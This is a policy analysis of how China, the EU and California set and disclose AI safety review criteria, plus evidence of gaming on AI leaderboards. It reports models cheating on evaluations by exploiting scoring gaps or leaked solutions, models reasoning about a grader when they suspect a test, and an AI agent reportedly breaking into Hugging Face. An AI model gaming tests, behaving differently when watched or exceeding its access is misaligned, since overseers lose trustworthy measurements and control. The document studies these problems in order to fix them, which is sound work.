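Press accounts have misreported some of these figures. The 5% limit on refusals applies only to questions the model should answer, although some reports apply it to all questions. The "2,000-question exam" in other reports matches the minimum size of the company's own question bank. Neither document gives the number of questions the regulator asks.

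The two refusal tests require a model to refuse some questions and answer others, so it cannot pass by refusing everything. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes. A company therefore has to train its model to give acceptable answers on some of the subjects where refusing would be safest.

The published pass marks are averages, so a model could meet them while failing every question on one risk. The standard sets a minimum of 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk. In a bank of 2,000 with 50 questions on terrorism, a model could give forbidden answers to all 50 and still score 97.5%. If 20 of the 500 questions it should refuse were about terrorism, it could answer all 20 and still refuse 96%. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this. Officials might well catch such a model with their own questions.

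It is also unclear how far the figures bind the regulator. The 2024 document lets a company report that it does not meet a provision and explain why. The overall conclusion is then that the company "partially" meets the requirements, but the document doesn't say whether such a company can expect approval. The 2025 standard describes its testing methods as "for reference".

Under the 2024 document, companies should also watch for dangers of the kind that worry American and British testers, including models that might deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. But the list of 31 risks does not mention these abilities, and there is no pass mark for them. A weapon recipe might count as a threat to national security, but a company could meet every figure in the table without finding out whether its model can write one. The government may be widening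 its interests. Chen (2026), in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, reported in July that the authorities had started building a benchmark that addresses data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

The standard's listed drafters include large companies such as Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, so they knew the requirements in advance and could argue about them. But any start-up can download the finished text, unlike that of the American framework for covered models.

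### What the regulator keeps to itself

The regulator receives the company's test questions but does not publish its own questions or any test results. From time to time it releases a batch of approved entries as a Word document, listing the company and product names, the type and purpose of the algorithm, and the filing number. There is no searchable database. The lists contain only approvals, so readers cannot tell how many applicants failed or why.

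Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify what companies submit, or whether they have the capacity to do so. A model could receive a filing number after specialists spent weeks on it, or after an official read a report and asked a few dozen questions. The public still hears about successes. In August 2026, for example, the Ministry of Water Resources announced that its own model, Shangshan, had cleared the process, according to China Daily's *China's water sector secures first generative AI model approval* (2026).

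Companies rarely publish safety results themselves. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, looked at 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that could be matched to the model, and only nine of those results were available by launch, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). The developers may have tested many of the others privately. They should have results ready to publish for any model behind a filed public service, since the filing includes a safety assessment.

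The published criteria are more useful to outside experts, who can build their own tests. *Benchmarking LLM Compliance with China AI Generated Content Regulations* (2026) describes a set of 2,303 questions based on China's content rules. Three legal experts judged 249 of the answers to check the automated grading. Chinese models complied more than the others, but high scores depended on refusing ambiguous or borderline questions. The researchers could not have found this side effect of the rules if the rules had been secret. Their results still can't show whether the regulator's own verdicts are right, because there are no published official scores to compare.

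### Guesswork and coaching

In July 2024, about five months after TC260 released the final version of its document, the Financial Times quoted an employee of an AI company in Hangzhou. Officials had tested the company's model at its office. The model failed, and the reason "wasn't very clear", so staff asked other companies what to do. The model passed on the second attempt after "a bit of guessing and adjusting", according to the extracts in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*.

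This account comes from one anonymous employee who spoke before the 2025 standard existed, and other companies may have had an easier time. But it is consistent with what the regulator publishes and what it withholds. The company could have known that it needed 90%, but not which answers officials disliked, and people can easily disagree about what counts as "harming the national image". The regulator could have helped without revealing any questions, for example by telling the company that its model gave unacceptable answers to 40 of the 120 questions on ethnic discrimination. The company would then have known which subject to work on, but would still have had to fix the model's answers across the whole subject, because it wouldn't know which 40 questions the model had failed.

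Companies can pay agencies for explanations that officials don't give. The Financial Times mentioned groups that help companies through the process, and by late 2025 the Wall Street Journal was describing agencies that work like test-preparation services, according to TelecomLive's *How specialised agencies are helping AI companies*. Some of this is probably ordinary compliance work, such as building the question banks. But an agency sees far more reviews than any one client. If it has 30 clients and each remembers 20 different questions, it could collect 600 of the regulator's questions. Its clients could then prepare their models for those questions, while a newcomer that can't afford the fee wouldn't know them. There is no public evidence of how many questions the agencies have collected or whether their clients pass more often.

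Companies can also game the review without knowing the questions. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations*, which relays the same Financial Times reporting, cites a developer at a Shanghai internet company who said that models have to answer during the official tests but that nobody checks once they are live. Some large models therefore refuse every question about President Xi Jinping after launch. If the developer is right, companies meet the limit on refusals during the review and ignore it afterwards. Regulators could catch this by repeating the refusal test on the live service, but not by using new secret questions before launch.

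### A model just below the pass mark

Suppose a company's chatbot gives acceptable answers to 89% of all the questions it might face. It should fail a test with a 90% pass mark, but if the test uses a sample of 1,000 questions, it has about a 17% chance of passing, because some samples are easier than others. It would give 890 acceptable answers on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.89 × 0.11), or about 9.9, so the 900 it needs is only about one standard deviation above its average.

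If the company can take five independent samples and needs to pass only once, its chance of passing rises to 1 − 0.83⁵, or about 60%, even though the chatbot has not improved.

| True rate of acceptable answers | Passes one sample of 1,000 | Passes at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 3% | 13% |
| 89% | 17% | 60% |
| 90% | 53% | 98% |
| 91% | 88% | Over 99% |

The 2025 standard is stricter than this, because people check one sample and software checks another. If the samples are independent and both methods judge answers correctly, the 89% chatbot has about a 3% chance of passing both on a given attempt, and about a 13% chance of doing so at least once in five attempts. If the company uses the same 1,000 questions for both checks, the chance goes back to about 17% per attempt. If the question bank has only 2,000 questions, a sample of 1,000 includes half of them and is less likely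 to be unusually easy, so the chance of passing a single sample falls to about 9%.

A second sample makes good models more likely to fail. A chatbot with a true rate of 91% should pass, but it would fail at least one of two independent samples about 23% of the time. A single sample of 4,000 would be fairer, because the 89% chatbot would pass about 2% of the time and the 91% chatbot would fail about 1% of the time. The company would need a larger question bank and more people to check the answers.

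A published pass mark makes repeat attempts more tempting. A company that scores 89.3% in its own test knows that it is close, and drawing another sample is easier than retraining the model. Under the 2024 document, companies don't have to report earlier samples that failed, so the regulator may see only the one that passed by chance. Keeping the pass mark secret would make it harder for a company to know when to stop, but honest developers wouldn't know what score they needed either. Asking companies to report every attempt and pool the results would work better. If five samples were pooled into 5,000 answers, the 89% chatbot would reach 90% only about 1% of the time.

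The regulator's hidden questions can help detect a chatbot that has been corrected only on its company's own test questions. The 2025 standard suggests that companies use their question banks to improve the model and then test it again. A company could correct the 220 bad answers in a bank of 2,000 and score 100% on it, while its chatbot still gave acceptable answers to only 89% of new questions. Officials would probably discover this by asking 1,000 questions of their own. But if they let the company resubmit the same chatbot four more times, with new secret questions each time, it would again have a 60% chance of passing at least one of the five tests.

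## The European Union and California: public rules and confidential reports

The European Union and California require developers to write their own safety criteria, follow them and report to a government office, rather than setting a required score as China's regulator does. The rules are public, but much of what developers report stays confidential. Developers can therefore tell what they must file and when, but not always whether officials will consider their criteria good enough. Neither government makes developers wait for approval before releasing a model.

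### What developers give the EU's AI Office

The EU's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers of models with "systemic risk" have the heaviest duties, and the Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Code of Practice* (2025) explains how to meet these duties. Developers can sign it or show compliance another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter wrote that they assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have to follow the chapter and worried that the 10²⁵ threshold was becoming outdated.

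A company that signs the safety chapter starts by writing a framework that divides each major risk into tiers, mostly by what a model can do. The framework also sets out the safeguards for each tier and who decides on a release. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, gets the full text, with nothing blacked out unless national security law requires it.

The company must also give the AI Office a report on each new model before putting it on the market, as the law firm BCLP explains. In the report, the company describes its tests, results and safeguards, and argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. It includes at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge for themselves what a score means. A company acting in good faith can finish the report up to 15 working days after release if it files an interim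 version first.

The company must report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within 15.

The public gets much less information. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) notes that all developers of general-purpose models have to publish a summary of their training data. Under the Code, a company also publishes summaries of its framework and model reports, but only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. It can leave out anything that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. Two companies could interpret "necessary" quite differently and both think they were complying.

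Article 78 of the Act requires officials and any outside experts they use to keep certain information confidential. It protects trade secrets and source code, inspections and investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified material. This list probably does not cover the mere fact that the AI Office has read a particular report. People in the EU can also ask the Commission for documents under a separate 2001 regulation. The Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure, so an applicant has some basis for challenging a refusal in court.

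### How the AI Office can examine a model

The AI Office normally starts with documents. It can demand information from developers and discuss their own tests with them. If the information is not enough to judge compliance, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can run its own evaluation of the model after consulting a board of member states' representatives. It can bring in independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. The demand has to state the legal basis, the reasons and a deadline.

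After that, the Commission can require better safeguards, restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Commission must tell the developer the exact grounds for a measure and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply, though it can skip the wait in an emergency. Anthropic says it got 90 minutes' notice and no details before the American order against Fable 5.

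These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risks. This account comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents some of the developers. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

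The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If ten companies each released four models a year, the unit would receive 40 model reports, more than one per staff member, on top of investigating incidents and running tests. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. He wanted the office to use its powers more actively, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026).

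### What California makes public and what it keeps

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025). It follows the "trust but verify" principle from *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million.

A company can work out before training whether a model will cross the EU's or California's threshold. The usual estimate of training computation is 6 × parameters × tokens. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 50 trillion tokens, takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (5 × 10¹³) = 6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is above the EU's threshold but below California's. Later fine-tuning counts towards California's total, so another 5 × 10²⁵ operations would bring the model under SB 53 as well.

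Each large developer must publish its safety framework, including the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. When it releases a model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

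SB 53 lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares several such laws and codes, notes that developers often publish their safety protocols in redacted form. SB 53 does not require developers to send California the original, whereas the AI Office receives it by default.

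Companies send other documents only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A company sends the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. It reports a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or tells a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Both kinds of report are exempt from California's Public Records Act, and the exemption has no public-interest test like the EU's. Officials may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. From 2027, the office will produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed.

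The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. A developer has to report losing control of a model, or the theft of its weights, only if someone dies or is injured as a result. If a model deceives its developer to get round its controls, that counts only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The state concluded that the break-in at Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

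On the five kinds of information, the two arrangements compare like this:

| Kind of information | European Union | California |
|---|---|---|
| Criteria and threshold | Developer writes them; AI Office gets the full text; public may get a summary | Developer writes and publishes them, with redactions |
| Procedure and timetable | Public law sets filing deadlines and the steps of an investigation | Public law sets filing deadlines; the state does not test models |
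| Test items and methods | AI Office gets descriptions and samples; public gets very little | Developer decides what to publish |
| Results | AI Office gets them in detail; public may get a high-level description | Public gets summaries; only the state hears about risks from internal use |
| Reasons for a decision | Developer gets the grounds for any measure against it | The Attorney General sets out his case in court if he sues |

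So European officials know more about a model's test results than Californian officials do, but the public has a stronger right to read the developer's criteria in California.

### What a developer can plan for

A company that intends to release a model on 1 June can plan most of its schedule in January. It has to publish its California report and file at least an interim report with the AI Office by 1 June, and the full European report is due by 22 June. These requirements don't depend on a classified score or on which officials the company knows. Confidentiality also helps, because the company can describe an unrepaired weakness to the AI Office without revealing it to criminals and competitors.

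Good written rules have not prevented every delay in releasing AI models in Europe. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) observes that companies have sometimes released new models late in both the EU and the UK, or not at all. The AI Act can't fully explain this, since it doesn't apply in the UK.

The calendar is much less help in predicting what the AI Office will decide. Suppose the company's framework requires extra safeguards once a model solves 70% of a set of hacking tasks, and the new model solves 60%. The company releases it in June without them. In October the AI Office decides that the threshold should have been 50% and asks for restrictions. The company followed every published procedure and still could not have foreseen this, because the Code requires it to justify its risk tiers but does not give the numbers. If the company hears nothing by October, it doesn't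 know whether the office approved of its reasoning or hasn't reviewed it yet.

California creates the opposite problem, because the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework but does not judge whether the framework's thresholds are any good. A company would find it very hard to break a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards to highly capable models", but it could easily break a promise to "have an outside group test any model that solves more than 60% of our hacking tasks", and a critic could easily check whether it had. The more specific promise is more useful to everyone else but exposes the company to more legal risk.

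There is still a decent case for letting developers write the criteria. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), on the laws in California, New York and Illinois, argues that regulation should start with compulsory transparency because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. A legislature that had fixed a hacking threshold in early 2025 would have chosen tests that the best models now pass easily. This supports letting companies revise their numbers often, but it doesn't justify frameworks with hardly any numbers.

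### How good the published frameworks are

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 51%, so most companies could have scored much higher by making promises that at least one competitor had already made.

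The companies scored lowest in areas that matter a lot for predicting a decision. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and thresholds often relied on words that nobody can measure, such as "severe". Most companies said they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate". Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. California's rule on justifying changes should now make such cases easier to spot.

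These percentages measure whether a commitment appears in a document, so a careful company that writes little down would score badly, and a careless one with a good drafting team could score well. The scoring also involved judgement, though the researchers published their reasons and supporting quotations for all 780 scores. Nuclear power is a demanding standard for an industry this young. The study dates from before SB 53 took effect, so it provides only a baseline for judging the law. Scoring the 2026 frameworks in the same way could show whether legal force has made them more precise or more evasive.

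Stelling and colleagues also noted that it was legally unclear what would count as a developer breaking its own framework. The question arose in practice in September 2026.

### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In May, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. The company promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four categories: hacking, biological and similar weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. The EU's Code singles out the same four risks, and OpenAI said the document explains how its practices match regulatory requirements.

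The Midas Project, a non-profit group that monitors AI companies, then found that the tiers were missing from OpenAI's reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026). The group alleged at least three violations. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal policy and given Astra the highest rating for hacking, but the Midas Project pointed out that this policy does not include an assessment of loss of control.

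The Midas Project could make this complaint only because OpenAI had publicly made a specific promise. If the framework had promised "a suitable assessment of relevant risks", the group would have had no clear breach to look for. The complaint is good evidence that public criteria let outsiders check a company, but it also gives other companies' lawyers a reason to avoid numbered tiers.

OpenAI has also signed the EU's Code, so the missing tiers may be in a confidential report in Brussels, which outsiders can't check. Even if they are, OpenAI might still have broken California's rule, which requires it to publish a summary of the assessments it makes under its framework. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so three violations would cost OpenAI up to $3 million. That is small for a company of its size, so the embarrassment probably matters more.

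### Whether anyone read the file

Only California's Attorney General can sue for those penalties, and SB 53 does not require him to answer a complaint like this one. If he investigated and decided that OpenAI was right, the public might not be able to tell whether he had even read the complaint.

The same is true of the confidential files. Two versions of the AI Office might each receive ten model reports. In one, the staff read all ten, find serious faults in two and persuade the companies to fix them privately. In the other, nobody opens the reports. Unless somebody leaks or the Commission chooses to announce something, people outside see ten models on sale in both cases, so the first office can't get credit for its work.

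California's annual reports will help outsiders a little by showing how many incidents the Office of Emergency Services reviewed, though probably not what it did about each one. So few companies are large enough to qualify that officials may have to leave out details to stop readers from guessing which company was involved. A report with no incidents would be hard to interpret, since the Hugging Face break-in would not have been in it. The law does not call for any public report on the quarterly summaries of internal risks. It also does not expressly tell the office to review them, although it does require a review of developers' incident reports.

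Outsiders can see legal action. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation of the break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued on 16 November, claiming that a lack of safeguards had led to the hack, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reported. He also accuses the company of deceptive safety claims and of being a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The case shows that California is willing to act, but OpenAI had made the break-in public in July, so it is little evidence of what officials do with a problem that only they have been told about.

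*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, presents the law mainly as a way to produce evidence. Governments that regulate AI early may get stuck with rules that don't work, but waiting may leave people exposed. Making companies disclose what they know should give legislators better evidence to work from. The report treats several questions as open, including which companies to cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. It also urges California to build up independent evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The report's contributors know the system well, and some now have a stake in it, as one has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

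Singer and colleagues describe the approach as one that empowers government bodies to verify what companies claim. SB 53 gives them few tools for this. It gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to test a model or demand the data behind a summary. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas, but someone first has to suspect a problem. The law protects employees who report problems to the Attorney General, but only if their job involves managing the risk of critical incidents. Europe has stronger powers of verification, but their use depends on whether 36 people have the time.

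A separate California law, SB 813, creates government-approved outside auditors, but developers don't have to hire them (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). In September Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend by 16 November whether independent verification should be compulsory.

With much less effort, the AI Office could also publish a sentence once a year such as "we received 40 model reports, read 31, asked questions about 12 and required changes to 3". California could do the same for its quarterly summaries. Publishing these numbers would reveal no trade secrets and would not help developers game a test, but it would show how many reports went unread, which is nine in this example.

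## AI leaderboards: what developers do when they know the test

Governments publish too little about their reviews for anyone to measure how often developers game them. Public AI leaderboards, websites that rank models by their test scores, provide much better evidence. Developers know a lot about these tests and badly want to do well on them, and researchers have compared scores on familiar questions with scores on new ones. But a developer who wants a high score on a leaderboard may want a low one on a government test of dangerous skills. The evidence is therefore a better guide to what developers can do with a known test than to what they would do in a review.

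Developers who know a test can inflate their scores in three ways. They can submit many versions of a model and publish only the best result, tune a model to the test's format without seeing the items, or train it on leaked items.

### Submitting many versions and keeping the best

Chatbot Arena, founded in 2023 and now called Arena, became the best-known leaderboard. A user types a request, two anonymous models answer it, and the user votes for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which AI model *i* has a strength πᵢ and beats AI model *j* with probability πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ). The ratings use the same scale as the American testing centre's ability scores, so a model with a 20-point lead should win about 53% of the time.

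Arena did not make developers publish the scores of private model versions they tested there, so it may be easier to game than it looks, even though users write new requests every day. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2 million Arena contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The researchers also collected 5,800 contests from the site between January and March 2025 and looked for anonymous, unreleased models. They found 27 from Meta, which was about to release its Llama 4 models, and 10 from Google, but none from academic laboratories. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they started the study after noticing that Arena seemed to show one of Cohere's models less often than its commercial rivals.

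Suppose a developer submits 27 equally good versions of a model, each with a true rating of 1,300, and their scores vary by luck with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of 27 draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean, so the developer can expect to publish a score of about 1,320. Most of that gain comes from the first ten versions. On average, the best of two versions scores about 6 points above the true rating, the best of ten about 15, and the best of 50 only about 22.

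A standard deviation of 10 points is realistic. Luck alone would produce it after about 1,200 votes on each version against evenly matched opponents, and Arena requires at least 1,000 votes. After 3,000 votes, the standard deviation would be about 6 points, and the best of 27 versions would gain about 13 points.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model to a live leaderboard. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. In a simulation, testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points.

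Arena replied that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores in their simulation arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said this would shrink to zero as new votes came in. It also noted that the two identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores was noise. That is correct, but a developer that publishes its best score takes advantage of this noise.

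If the versions are equally good, Arena has the better argument about the size of the gain. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above average, the scores would need a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck would produce after 1,000 votes. A gain that large would require versions that differ in quality, so part of it would be genuine. For example, if real differences and luck each had a standard deviation of 10 points, the best-scoring of 27 versions would be about 28 points above average, and half of that lead would be real. Arena argued that helping developers find their best model is good.

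The two sides also disagreed about whether the rules were fair. Singh and colleagues described private testing as an undisclosed privilege for a few companies. Arena said it had published its rules on unreleased models in March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for.

Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dates from April 2026 and still lets developers test many unreleased versions and withdraw them. If a developer then releases one of them, Arena marks its score as preliminary until it has enough fresh votes. An earlier policy, from when the site was called LMArena, applied a similar mark only if the developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, and removed it after 2,000 fresh votes. Fresh votes are a good way to correct a lucky score, but they work more slowly if the old votes still count. For example,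 if Arena combined 1,200 lucky votes with 2,000 fresh ones, a 20-point advantage would fall to about 7.5 points.

### Tuning to the format

Collecting new votes doesn't correct the ranking of a model that its developer has tuned to please voters, because new voters will like it for the same reason. The leaderboard's operators said that Meta's Llama 4 entry in April 2025 was a "customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They said Meta should have made this clearer, and they added the publicly downloadable version to the site for comparison.

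Developers can tune a model more easily if they have seen many of the users' requests. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. Also, 7.3% of the requests in a December 2024 sample appeared again word for word in January, so a company with much of the December data had already seen part of the January test.

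To estimate how much training on Arena data helps, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, varying only the share of Arena data. They compared each copy with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B on 500 difficult requests from Arena users, and also tested each copy on MMLU, a public exam in academic subjects.

| Share of Arena data in training | Wins against Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
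| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the "112%" gain in the paper's summary. Arena objected that the experiment used a fixed set of requests and an AI judge, so it does not measure a gain on the leaderboard itself. The objection is fair, but the experiment still shows that a model can improve a lot on one kind of test without getting better at another. Whether that counts as gaming depends on what the test is for. A model that gives better answers to what people ask is arguably a better chatbot, even if it scores no higher on tests of law or chemistry.

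### Training on leaked items

In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software faults that the American testing centre also uses, and retired it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reported that every frontier model the company tested could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem, for some of the tasks. This could have happened without cheating, because the tasks come from public code that many developers use for training.

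*What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?* (2026) reports that researchers built a new test set some years ago for ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled photographs, and found the ranking of models largely unchanged. A public test can therefore remain useful for comparing models even after developers have worked with it for years.

Recent results for language models are less reassuring. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that when researchers reworded 100 MMLU questions to refer to things indirectly, six models' accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points, and by almost 20 in law and ethics. Most of those models are now old, and indirect wording may make a question harder.

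In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested two recent Chinese models on 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a public software test, and on versions of the same tasks with changed requirements or starting code. On the changed versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi-K3.1-Pro's from 83.8% to 68.0%. Datacurve AI had published DeepSWE only in July 2026, and Vaughan (2026), in *DeepSWE and the End of Benchmark Saturation*, described its tasks as contamination-free. Some of the drop may well be because the changed tasks are harder. If they are no harder, the advantage of a new public test lasted about four months.

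Qin and colleagues also found more direct evidence in base models, which developers had not yet trained to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing. After answering, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test, with the official answers. It did this for 96% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, and copied a misspelling of "example". DeepSeek's base model did so for 9%.

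When the researchers marked every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last among the four models. The lower score underestimates the model's ability, since it could probably have solved some of those items without having seen them. But the drop shows that an outsider can rely on little of the original lead.

A test's scoring rules can also leak. In one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, a model must harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, but the instructions don't mention vocal ranges. When the researchers asked Kimi-K3.1-Pro to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden scoring rules check. On 9 of 63 tasks, the model stated rules during normal work that it had apparently never received, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. These counts are approximate because an AI judge made them.

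### When the model does the cheating

A score can be wrong even if the developer has done nothing improper. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman describe how the American testing centre used an AI tool to search the records of its past tests for cheating by the models themselves. They found two kinds. Sometimes a model came across information that gave away the solution, for instance on the internet. In other cases it exploited a gap in the automatic scoring and got credit without doing the task as intended.

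Models can evidently find flaws in a test's scoring even when the test is kept internal. On one public hacking test, they succeeded by cheating in at least 0.3% of the records. On SWE-bench Verified, each kind of cheating found produced a successful result in 0.1% to 0.2% of the records. On one of the centre's internal hacking tests, the figure was 4.8%, enough to raise the average score by nearly 5 points.

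CAISI counts these cases as cheating whether or not the model broke an explicit rule, because either way the test has failed to measure what the evaluator wanted. They also make comparisons unfair to models that do the task as intended. According to NIST, when Scale AI, another evaluator, blocked access to a website that stores many benchmarks, performance fell by about 15%. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes, stating clearly what a model may do and reading the records afterwards. CAISI has also encouraged evaluators to say how they reviewed the records when they publish results. It suggests using AI tools to read the records, because spot checks can miss rare behaviour.

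Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested. LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* reports that the model often reasoned about a "grader", even when there wasn't one. A model that suspects a test may behave differently than it would in ordinary use, so a reviewer can get a misleading result even if every test item is secret.

### Knowing the criteria and knowing the items

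The worst distortions on these leaderboards came from developers knowing the test items. Keeping the criteria secret would not have prevented this, and secrecy can even make such distortions worse. Suppose a task tells a model to "save the results", but the scoring software accepts only a file called "output_final". A model that solves the problem but picks another filename fails, while one that has seen the scoring software passes. If the instructions gave the filename, knowing it in advance would give no advantage.

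OpenAI found that models that had already seen tasks in SWE-bench Verified had extra information that helped them pass. It then recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* later estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, many because the tests required details that the instructions left out. OpenAI's automated review flagged 200 of the 731 tasks, and the other 73% or so seemed sound. A model that scored 80.3% must therefore have passed some of the flagged tasks. It may have been lucky, or the tests may have been too lenient, as some of the faulty ones were, but it may also have known what the tests required.

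Publishing criteria does encourage developers to tune their models to them, as the Llama 4 entry shows. How much harm this does depends on how closely the criteria match what the tester cares about. People's preference for a model's answers is a loose measure of its quality, and a developer can increase it by making the model more charming. Testing whether a model can repair faults in large programs it has never seen is much closer to the real aim, and a developer that trains for this will mostly end up with a model that programs better. So a government can describe the skills it tests and what counts as success without revealing the tasks, although a numerical threshold would still give developers a target.

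### What the remedies cost

Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, thinks they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). The usual remedies each deal with part of the problem, and most make it harder for someone else to repeat the test:

| Remedy | What it helps prevent | Cost in reproducibility |
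|---|---|---|
| Held-out items | Training on the items | Outsiders can't repeat the test or look for faulty items |
| Rotation | Reliance on items that have leaked | Scores from different rounds aren't directly comparable |
| One-shot submission | Picking the best of many scores | One score doesn't show how much was luck |
| Logging all attempts | Hiding the worse scores | None, if the log is public |
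| Publishing old items after use | Faults that nobody outside ever sees | Outsiders have to wait, and later models may have trained on the items |

The SWE-Bench Pro audit shows why holding test items out makes their faults harder to find. OpenAI could find the faults because it could read the tasks. It asked five software engineers to review each task that its first automated check had flagged, and they judged 249 of them broken, more than the automated review had. The British institute's record has no similar example of an outsider finding faults in published tasks.

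A tester can reduce this drawback by showing people what the hidden items are like. *M-GATE* (2026), a test of language skills, keeps its items private but releases examples that it doesn't use for scoring. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description of PortBench, its private software test.

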